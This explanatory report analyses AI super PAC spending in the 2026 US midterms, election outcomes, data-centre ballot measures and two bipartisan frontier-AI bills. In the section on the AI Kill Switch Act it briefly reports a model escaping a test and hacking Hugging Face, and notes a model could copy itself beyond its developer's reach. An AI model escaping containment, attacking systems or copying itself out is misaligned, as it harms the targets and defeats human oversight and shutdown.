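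Some donors support the aim without sharing the groups' politics. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to scare politicians into silence, as he thought crypto money had done in 2024. Eliosoff has given to both Democrats and Republicans who seem open to taking AI risks seriously. Donors who share his concern can fund protection for politicians, as he does, or fund attacks that make the industry's help less attractive, though these attacks also give politicians something new to fear.

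### The attack on Jimmy Gomez

BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, protested the campaign against Gomez, telling Guardrails that Latino families need AI safeguards and that Gomez had been fighting for them. Other Democrats warned that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

The second warning would apply to Democrats in closely contested districts, but it did not apply to Gomez's race, where the alternative was further to the left. Guardrails seems to have recognized the danger, because it opposed no other Democrat in the general election.

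BOLD PAC's first point is more serious. Guardrails announced that it was targeting candidates backed by AI industry PACs, and the report of its announcement cites no vote or statement by Gomez on AI. Industry support is an unreliable guide to a politician's views, since Leading the Future also supported Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. If industry support were the only test, Guardrails should have opposed Moran, and Leading the Future could damage any supporter of regulation by endorsing them.

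Thomas's test partly answers this, because it requires a candidate to oppose real regulation as well as take the money. If Guardrails applied both conditions, it needed to show voters that Gomez opposed real regulation. Voters could reasonably ask why a Democrat kept quiet after Leading the Future's endorsement, but keeping quiet about a supporter is much less serious than voting against safeguards. After the election, Guardrails restated its aim as making "AI money politically toxic", according to Gage. That suggests a return to the simpler test of whether a candidate took the money, which is easier to explain in an advertisement but less fair to individual politicians.

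### The risk of losing Republican votes

Leading the Future responded to the growing pro-regulation spending by telling Curi that AI legislation will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be "building a broad coalition for action". The group benefits if its opponents stop attacking its candidates, but it is right about the 60 votes. A law that Republicans regard as a Democratic weapon will be hard to pass, and future Republican majorities might try to repeal it.

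The organizers reply that Republican leaders have already chosen a side. Thomas said that the Trump administration and Republican leaders stood against most Americans on AI, and that it was important for Democrats to step into that space "boldly". Flaherty said after the election that AI had been "a jump ball" at the start of the campaign, with voters unsure whom to trust, and that Trump had since given Democrats the advantage. Ganapathy saw "zero risk" in opposing the heads of big technology companies at that moment.

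Their reply makes sense as electoral advice for Democrats, but passing a law is a different problem. Republicans who fear losing their seats might support safeguards, but only if doing so would spare them some attacks. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, targeted Republicans in winnable seats and would have had good reason to oppose them even if they had better records on AI. A Republican who expects to be attacked either way may as well stay with Trump, who can at least offer an endorsement.

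Guardrails is better placed to make its threat conditional because it has shown that it will oppose a Democrat. To use that advantage, it would also have to leave alone some Republicans who break with their party. Its website quotes a survey in which 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI. Some Republican politicians are already free to act on that opinion, including Ron DeSantis, who has distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry.

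### Anton Leicht's objection

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht worries about politicians who want to regulate AI but disagree with the established groups about how. His example is about Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Brad Carson heads, rather than Guardrails or Tomorrow Together. In mid-2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft Great American AI Act of nearly 300 pages. It would have turned the strongest state rules on frontier AI into enforceable federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have preempted many state laws on AI development.

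Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the draft and ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the group's advertising ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one advertisement ended with images of a vigil for dead children. He asks whether a politician with another unorthodox proposal would now risk publishing it, or would expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it".

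Leicht acknowledges that he liked the bill and that it would probably have failed anyway. He has no count of legislators who kept quiet because of the advertisements. He also accepts that the bill's opponents had a coherent reason to fight it. They expected public concern to produce a better deal later, and many of their allies in unions and child-safety groups would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. Attacking an early compromise can be sensible if a better one is coming, but it is a mistake if the attacks frighten off the people who would have to negotiate the better one.

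The objection applies more to Tomorrow Together's message than to Guardrails' method. Guardrails penalizes candidates for an association with Leading the Future, and a legislator can publicly reject that association and still propose almost any law. Tomorrow Together attacks a vote to block state AI laws, and a similar advertisement could target a legislator who voted for preemption in exchange for mandatory safety testing. A 30-second advertisement has little room to explain that the 2025 ban offered no federal safeguards in return, while a later bill did.

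Leicht proposes more groups with different politics, so that safety proposals can reach every kind of candidate without one small network controlling the money. He notes that a left-wing populist might never work with an organization tied to an AI company. Guardrails is close to what such a politician would need, so his essay is partly an argument for it. He would prefer that these organizations first persuade politicians to care about AI, because he thinks more spending on hard-fought elections achieves little once a candidate has a message that works. The attack advertisements could lead a cautious legislator to care about AI or to avoid the subject, and a group that names no law it wants passed does little to encourage that legislator to care.

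## The November 2026 results and what the money can be credited with

In the general election of 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and every candidate Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed lost. The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Leading the Future lost the most expensive close race it entered. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But almost anyone who spent against Republicans that autumn could claim a good record.

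### Spending and results by group

| Group | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network | More than $63 million by its own count, over the whole election cycle | 10 of 17 congressional candidates won |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5 million announced | All 6 targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | About $1.8 million against four of its targets | All 5 targets lost |
| Leading the Future | About $10 million in the general election | Lost 1 or 3 competitive races, depending on the count; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
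| Alliance for a Better Future | About $2.1 million on four Senate candidates | All 4 lost |

Bloomberg counted Public First's candidates. The Guardrails figure is the sum of the $1.2 million the group announced for its first three targets and the $612,000 it spent against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. It excludes whatever Guardrails spent against Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group on the industry's side, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas.

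Gage gives the combined record of Guardrails and Tomorrow Together as 11 for 11. Ten candidates lost, because the record counts Husted twice, once for each group that opposed him.

Gage also says that Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered, which were Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, Aaron Flint's race in Montana and Buckhout's race. Others count only Graham's race. The count probably depends partly on whether primary spending is included, since White records the network's $509,000 for Buckhout as help in her primary. The spending figures for Graham also differ. Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records, White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money and Stan reported $4.8 million.

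The totals for the whole cycle also need reconciling. Gage's $72.3 million consists of $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the pro-regulation side. This figure comes from Transformer's tracker and covers only independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs. The tracker collects new FEC filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million, which exceeds the $44.4 million the tracker counts for all pro-regulation groups combined. Of that $44.4 million, Tomorrow Together announced $6.5 million, and You Can Push Back and DREAM NYC, the two committees that helped Public First support Alex Bores, had spent at least $4.5 million. That leaves no more than about $33 million for Public First's super PACs. Both totals can be right if the other $30 million or so is spending that the tracker does not count,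 such as the nonprofit's $15 million project to support Republicans. If Public First's announced income of at least $100 million is also right, it had over $30 million left before staff and running costs. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

The committees' full post-election reports were due on 3 December. They should add more information about donors than about advertising, because the committees had already reported their advertising.

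White's tracker, which uses its own list of committees, shows $79 million in AI spending across 68 seats, according to Stan. The $250 million in White's headline also includes about $170 million from the crypto industry.

Much of the AI money was spent on Bores's June primary rather than the November elections. Fortune put the spending in support of him at $19 million, more than two fifths of everything the pro-regulation super PACs spent. Leading the Future spent nearly 30% of the industry side's total opposing him.

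### Ricketts, Wiener and Florida's 25th district

Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, the best-known Republican winner on Public First's list, kept his seat against an independent, Dan Osborn, in what White calls an unexpectedly challenging contest. Public First had spent $263,000 on Ricketts in the primary. Fairshake then spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election, about fifty times as much, probably because Ricketts sits on the Senate Banking Committee. If Ricketts won because of outside money, that money almost certainly came from the crypto industry.

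Scott Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi had held for decades. As a state senator, he wrote SB 53, the California law that Governor Hochul wanted New York to copy. He also wrote a stricter bill, which California's governor vetoed. In October, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. The national swing can't explain his victory, because a Democrat was certain to hold the seat. But Wiener had represented the city in the state senate for almost ten years, so he needed less help than most candidates to become known.

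Wiener's win shows other legislators that someone who writes AI safety laws can reach Congress, which Bores's defeat had put in doubt. It is weaker evidence that such a candidate can win when the industry campaigns against them, because Leading the Future did not run a campaign against Wiener like the one it ran against Bores.

In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future, the industry's network, supported Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, and Public First's Republican committee supported Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, which gave Leading the Future its only victory outside safe seats. The excellent year for Democrats is a simpler explanation for his win than the industry's money, and it also applies to most of the races that the pro-regulation groups won.

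### Party explains most of the results

Democrats flipped seven Senate seats and, according to Gage, more than 40 House seats. One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where the party had not won a Senate race since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

Gage's guide covers 20 races between a Democrat and a Republican in which an AI group had taken a side, leaving out the industry's safe seats. Democrats won all 20, so party alone was enough to predict every result. Picking the side with pro-regulation money would have been wrong in four races, because Public First backed Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama, and Singer.

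Individual voters were almost as predictable. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), a survey of about 79,500 voters, found that 98% of Democrats and 93% of Republicans voted for their own party's House candidate. Independents, who made up a third of the sample, preferred Democrats by 56% to 39%. Those figures imply a national Democratic lead of nine or ten points. Persuasive advertising had a limited audience, mostly independents who were already moving towards the Democrats.

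This accounts for the difference between Public First's record and those of the two newer groups. By late October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). A group that mostly attacked Republicans was bound to do well, while Public First, which also supported Republicans, would have lost some races however good its advertising was. In a good year for Republicans, Public First would probably have had a better record than the newer groups.

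Defending Our Values spent about $3.4 million helping De La Cruz, Mealer and Marques, nearly half of what it spent in support of Republicans. All three won their nominations and then lost to Democrats. Marques lost even though the district had been redrawn to favour Republicans. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won the Senate race by about 55% to 43%, and no normal House campaign could have overcome a swing that large.

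If the swing to the Democrats casts doubt on what Guardrails achieved, it also casts doubt on the claim that the industry's money was useless or harmful. Leading the Future's three losing candidates in close races were all Republicans, and so were the four Senate candidates Alliance for a Better Future supported. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and the nickname may still have hurt Graham. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may have been right, but November's results are weak evidence of that.

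### Why win rates mislead

A high win rate can mean little, as Fairshake's record shows. After the election, a spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. But White found that its candidates won all 74 races with a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

White's split covers 92 races, of which Fairshake won 84, or 91%. If the network had backed the same 74 favourites and chosen sides in the other 18 races by coin toss, it would have won nine of those on average, for a total of 83, or 90%. Fairshake, which spent $154.5 million, therefore won one more race than this method would be expected to yield.

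A network can also raise its win rate by backing more candidates in safe seats. If Fairshake had sent small sums to another 100 certain winners, its win rate would have reached 96% without influencing any more races.

Both AI networks had impressive records before the general election because they had competed in primaries with clear favourites. In July, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had won ten of its 11 races. Both networks did worse in the general election because many Republican candidates were in trouble. By November, Public First's record was 10 out of 17, and Leading the Future had lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina.

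Counting dollars instead of races solves part of the problem. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported candidates who lost, which looks much worse than 92%. But a few very expensive contests dominate that figure, with Husted's defeat in Ohio and two House defeats accounting for $58.6 million. By this measure, a network could win dozens of close, cheap races and still look like a failure because of Ohio.

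The definition of a competitive race matters too. White's *Election results* counts races that the Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups or as leaning to one side in late October, after much of the advertising had run. If a group's spending in September had given its candidate a comfortable lead in a close race, that race would be left out and the group would get no credit. Ratings from before the spending began would be fairer.

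### What a fair comparison would require

A fair baseline for Tomorrow Together would be the results of similar Republicans it did not attack. The four House seats it targeted were among more than 40 that changed hands, so Democrats won at least 36 others without its help. Citation Needed lists races where AI companies' staff gave money to candidates but no tracked super PAC advertised. Two Republican House incumbents on that list were in competitive seats, Zach Nunn in Iowa and Mike Lawler in New York, and both lost. Two races are too few for a comparison group, but they show that vulnerable Republicans could lose without an AI group campaigning against them.

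Guardrails and Tomorrow Together opposed nine Republicans between them, and all nine lost, which is less remarkable than it looks. If each had a 90% chance of losing without any advertising, all nine would lose about 39% of the time, and at 80% each, they would all lose 13% of the time. Both figures assume the races were independent, but in a national swing candidates of one party tend to lose together, which makes a sweep more likely. The groups also chose their targets in the autumn, when polls already showed which Republicans were weak.

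Margins are more informative than wins, because an advertisement that takes two points off an opponent's margin has worked even if the opponent still wins. A researcher could predict each result from the district's past votes, the national swing and whether an incumbent was running, and then check whether the targets did worse than predicted. Nine races are too few for this test. If such predictions usually miss by about five points, the average over nine races would be uncertain by about 1.7 points. Advertising would have to reduce the targets' margins by more than three points on average for anyone to confidently tell its effect from chance.

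Effects of that size are rare in the research on general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Most of the experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail rather than television. The exceptions included contact long before election day, though its effect faded, and races in which a candidate held unusually unpopular positions. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels do not decide most people's votes.

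Television advertising may be somewhat more effective. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements, nearly all from the 2016 presidential campaign, on about 34,000 people and found that they changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covered elections from 2000 to 2018 and found larger effects in races below the presidency, where voters know less about the candidates.

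These studies suggest that AI groups had a better chance of changing the outcome in primaries than in November, and more influence over House races than over the races of famous senators. Crypto's results in 2026 fit this pattern. White found that crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million supported winners. In the general election, Fairshake, the largest of these PACs, lost three of its four competitive races.

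### Where the advertisements may have mattered

Jimmy Gomez's defeat in Los Angeles is the result Guardrails Alliance can most plausibly claim to have influenced. The Democratic swing cannot explain why a sitting Democrat lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. The party label could not guide Democratic voters in that race as it did in most others, so advertising had more opportunity to influence them. The race was also too close to call the morning after the election. But Gonzales-Torres may have benefited from a general mood against established Democrats, and nobody has published evidence that the advertisements changed the result.

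Flint's race in Montana and Jay Feely's in Arizona were also undecided that morning, so all of Guardrails' first three targets were among the four races that White listed as too close to call. California and Arizona often count slowly, so a delay does not always mean a very small margin. Still, Guardrails had picked contests where swaying one voter in a hundred might change the winner. Spending $1.2 million on three such races was a sensible use of a small budget, whether or not it changed any of the results.

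Tomorrow Together has a weaker claim to have beaten Husted. He lost to Sherrod Brown by about five points, even though the crypto industry spent more than $64 million on the race. Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas combined, less than a twentieth of what crypto spent in Ohio. Since crypto's money could not save Husted, a much smaller sum probably did not defeat him. Tomorrow Together's message may have been more effective than crypto's, but it would have had to be many times more effective per dollar.

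The money may have had more effect in Kansas, because advertising costs less there than in Ohio and White found only $81,000 in AI money on Marshall's side. But Marshall was one of seven Republicans whose Senate seats changed hands that night, and Tomorrow Together had opposed only two of them.

Public First's best claim to have changed a result in November is in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans and Democrat Manny Rutinel won. You Can Push Back had already spent $977,000 helping Rutinel in the primary. If either committee changed who went to Congress, it was probably You Can Push Back, because any Democrat who won the primary would have had a good chance against Evans that year. Public First's strongest claim from the whole cycle is still Valerie Foushee's narrow primary victory in North Carolina.

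### How much voters cared about AI

Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) interpreted such figures strongly, describing data centres as "a top issue" for most voters.

Other issues ranked higher than AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that more people named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They call it "unclear how strongly AI impacted the results", although the Center would gain from a bolder claim. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (2026) reports that voters cared most about economics and that Democrats led on everything except immigration. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026),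 citing the AP Voter Poll, reports that most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

Respondents could call several issues major factors, so 56% does not mean that most people voted mainly on the basis of AI. The question also combined AI with data centres, so someone worried about an electricity bill and someone worried about losing control of advanced models would have given the same answer.

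CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers the best test of whether the issue moved votes between the parties. Large majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, and most opponents voted for Democrats. But most Republicans were opposed too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The link between opposing data centres and voting Democratic may therefore mostly show that Democrats are more likely to oppose them.

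Democrats had a 21-point lead on data centres among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That is about twice the party's national lead in the House vote, which suggests that the subject was better for Democrats than most. The comparison is rough because it sets battleground voters against the whole country. Climate Power also has an interest in the result, since it wants Democrats to campaign on the issue.

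In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) ranks anger about AI behind prices, Iran and corruption as a cause of the Republican defeat. He points to Gina Hinojosa, who unseated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and to Brown, who called Husted "the face of data centers". Both candidates evidently thought the message would help. But Talarico won by 12 points on the same Texas ballot, so the moratorium may not have decided Hinojosa's race. Chow's conclusion that anger over data centres helped to fuel Democratic victories is reasonable if "helped" means a modest contribution in some places, but the exit polls do not support a stronger claim.

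### The data centre ballot measures

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought, because people voted directly on data centres, with no parties listed. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, according to Gage. Almost 20 of these were in Ohio. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The measures differed in severity. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Semafor's report that Edgewater, Florida, voted to write a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data centre companies that want tax breaks. Other places voted for moratoriums, some on particular projects.

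The Democratic swing cannot explain the result. A nine- or ten-point lead in the national House vote would not produce 40 victories out of 41 if opinion on data centres followed party lines. Many Republicans must also have voted against the projects, which agrees with CBS's finding. The places that voted were not a random sample, because a town is more likely to hold a vote if a developer has proposed a project and residents have organized against it. The measures therefore show how people react when a project is proposed in their own community, and they may overstate how strongly other Americans feel.

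The super PACs can take little credit for these votes. Their reported spending went to congressional races, and local residents had begun organizing against data centres before any of the groups advertised in a general election.

The measures also dealt with land, electricity, water and tax breaks, and none of them would require a company to test a model or report a safety incident. The industry's clearest and least partisan defeat of the night was on an issue that the richest pro-regulation network had not taken up.

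## How the groups compare, and what has happened to party lines on AI

Four groups campaigned for stronger AI rules in 2026, with different funding, methods and ties to the parties. The last row of the table describes their main opponent.

| Group | Legal form | Founders and known money | Parties | Tactic | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Nonprofit with three super PACs | A former congressman from each party; Anthropic, its employees and unnamed donors | Backs candidates of both | Helps allies, mostly with advertising about other subjects | Disclosure, outside checks on frontier models, chip export controls |
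| Guardrails Alliance | Super PAC and nonprofit | Democratic organizers; unions, progressive groups and technology workers | Mostly opposes Republicans | Tells voters which candidates the industry supports | Less AI money in politics and "meaningful" safety rules |
| Tomorrow Together | PAC | Former aides to Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders | Opposes Republicans | Attacks them over AI and tests messages for Democrats | State power to regulate, company liability, lower household bills |
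| Humans First | Advocacy organization | A Tea Party veteran as chair; a loan from the Center for AI Safety | Organizes conservatives | Letters, town halls and a bus tour | Government testing of powerful models, limits on data centres |
| Leading the Future | Super PACs and a nonprofit | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president and his wife | Backs candidates of both | Supports likely winners; attacked Alex Bores | National rules in place of state laws |

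### Shared demands, different enemies

All four pro-regulation groups ask for things that most Americans already want. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. The groups therefore have to convince politicians rather than the public, and all four regard the industry's money as the main obstacle.

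Leading the Future says it wants safeguards too, but Public First Action regularly accuses it of fighting regulation in private while asking for a federal standard in public. Public First Action also told Transformer that "anti-regulatory voices" were trying to buy the election.

The groups disagree about whether they need Republicans. Public First wants Republican legislators to feel safe supporting AI rules. Tomorrow Together wants voters to see Republicans as the industry's party, and each advertisement that persuades them makes Public First's job harder. Humans First's conservative members may not support a cause they associate with Democrats.

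The groups do not divide strictly into those that reward candidates and those that punish them. Guardrails Alliance is known for its attacks, but Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that it also backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race. El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate it and a ban on superintelligence. Early in the year, Irwin, in *What the first AI elections tell us*, contrasted Public First's willingness to help candidates it liked with Leading the Future's habit of claiming "sure-fire winners as its own". Public First later supported many likely winners too.

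The groups also worry about different harms. Public First's agenda covers catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, while Guardrails and Tomorrow Together mostly object to the economic and political power of AI companies. Their advertising did not reflect this difference. Tomorrow Together's ads mentioned the end of the world. Public First and Leading the Future together spent more than $50 million on ads in nearly 50 races, and those ads largely avoided AI, according to Curi.

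Backing both parties did not make the groups' advertising less partisan. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In one, Leading the Future's Democratic committee praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA". Another advertisement called Chris Gober, whom the same network supported in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two committees took much the same approach.

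### Two bills with sponsors from both parties

On 23 July 2026, members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI, each with sponsors from both parties.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) | Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) |
| Companies covered | Any that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with further duties for the largest | Those with at least $500 million in related revenue and a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop |
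| Main duty | Disclose risks and submit to outside checks | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the system |
| Emergency power | The Commerce Secretary can restrict or suspend a model | The Homeland Security Secretary can order a slowdown or shutdown |

The FRONTIER Act would set three tiers of requirements for AI developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deployed the model, and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for an annual independent audit. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion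 and $10 billion in development spending, would need a licensed outside organization to assess their precautions continuously.

If that organization decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. A longer order would require written findings and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

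These powers go further than New York's final RAISE Act, but developers would not need the government's permission to release a model. The test of adequate precautions is also generous, since the precautions would only have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could accept a great deal of risk on that basis. Each developer would choose its own assessor, which gives assessors a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill's sponsors evidently saw this danger, because the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the industry.

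In return for these federal duties, states could no longer set their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws including the RAISE Act and California's SB 53. States would keep laws that protect children, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. The clause is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and the FRONTIER Act would probably meet Public First's condition for preemption in most respects.

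The bill grew out of a draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in early June. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carson's group, advertised against Trahan. Seven weeks later, she and Obernolte introduced a revised version. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan kept working on AI despite the attacks that worried Anton Leicht, though they may have deterred other legislators.

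The AI Kill Switch Act is simpler. It would require developers of powerful models to be able to stop them, which no law now requires, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would let the government respond in stages, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, and companies would have to preserve records of what went wrong. Carson endorsed the bill on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as did Brendan Steinhauser on behalf of the Alliance for Secure AI.

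Lieu and Moran presented the bill as a response to an incident that month in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the bill would require companies to report only incidents outside testing that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and apparently did far less harm, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would count loss of control over a model as a serious incident. A shutdown requirement also would not stop a model that had copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control.

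### What the sponsors show about the parties

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, for different reasons. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill a first step. These reasons are compatible because a law that covers only a few very large companies can be strict with them and leave everyone else alone.

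The bill's six sponsors are still a tiny part of the 435-member House, and they sought equal numbers from each party so they could call it bipartisan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Because the bill has not had a vote, nobody knows how many Republicans would have supported it against the president's wishes. The bills also expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

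Other measures did little better. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, showed only one enacted by early August, the 2025 law against sexual deepfakes. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick way to do it.

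No Republican sponsored the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in December 2025, six days after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Quiver Quantitative's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* (2025) lists 11 sponsors, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them. Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, two Republicans who had opposed the moratorium, did not join them. They may not have wanted to sign a liberal Democrat's bill, but signing would also have meant opposing Trump's new order.

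The basis for bipartisan cooperation on AI changed within a year. In mid-2025, Republicans and Democrats united to defend state powers, voting 99–1 in the Senate, and hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk. A year later, the members of Congress working across party lines were writing bills about that risk, one of which would take some powers away from the states.

### Is public opinion dividing by party?

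In a survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% of all respondents thought it was developing too slowly.

The 22-point gap doesn't show that the parties have moved apart in the year since the 2025 Pew poll on concern about AI, which found a one-point gap, because the two polls asked different questions. Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, while the newer survey's question was about the pace of development. A Republican can feel uneasy about chatbots and still think the Trump administration has the pace about right. Pollsters would have to ask the same question repeatedly to show whether the gap is growing.

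The September survey suggests that the parties disagree more about how things are going than about what the government should do. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize human control, workers and innovation. They differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. Voters in both parties also seem to agree widely on specific safety measures. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters, including majorities of both parties, wanted companies to have a guaranteed way to shut down powerful models. The institute favours regulation, and few people would object to an off switch, so the poll probably overstates support for the bill itself.

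Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In the September survey, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The later polls for Tomorrow Together and Climate Power showed much larger Democratic leads, but they covered only voters in contested areas, so they can't establish that Democrats gained ground nationally.

Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. That gives Democrats an opportunity, but voters who dislike Trump's policy do not necessarily trust Democrats to write a better one.

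### Republicans against the White House

Most of the Republican disagreement is between the White House and people who otherwise support it. In September, Trump answered AI executives' warnings by calling himself "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). By then, dozens of his allies had signed the Humans First letter on testing, and Moran had sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

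Trump has also said that communities that oppose data centres would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. Most Republican voters do not want a data centre near them, so his criticism applied to many of his own supporters.

Vice President JD Vance is a populist who distrusts AI companies but opposes regulating them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, reports that Vance fears large companies will use regulation to keep out smaller competitors. When AI executives asked for government oversight, he said their request felt like a "Trojan horse". This argument is a serious problem for Public First, because every time Anthropic asks for stricter rules, Republicans who dislike large technology companies have another reason to be suspicious.

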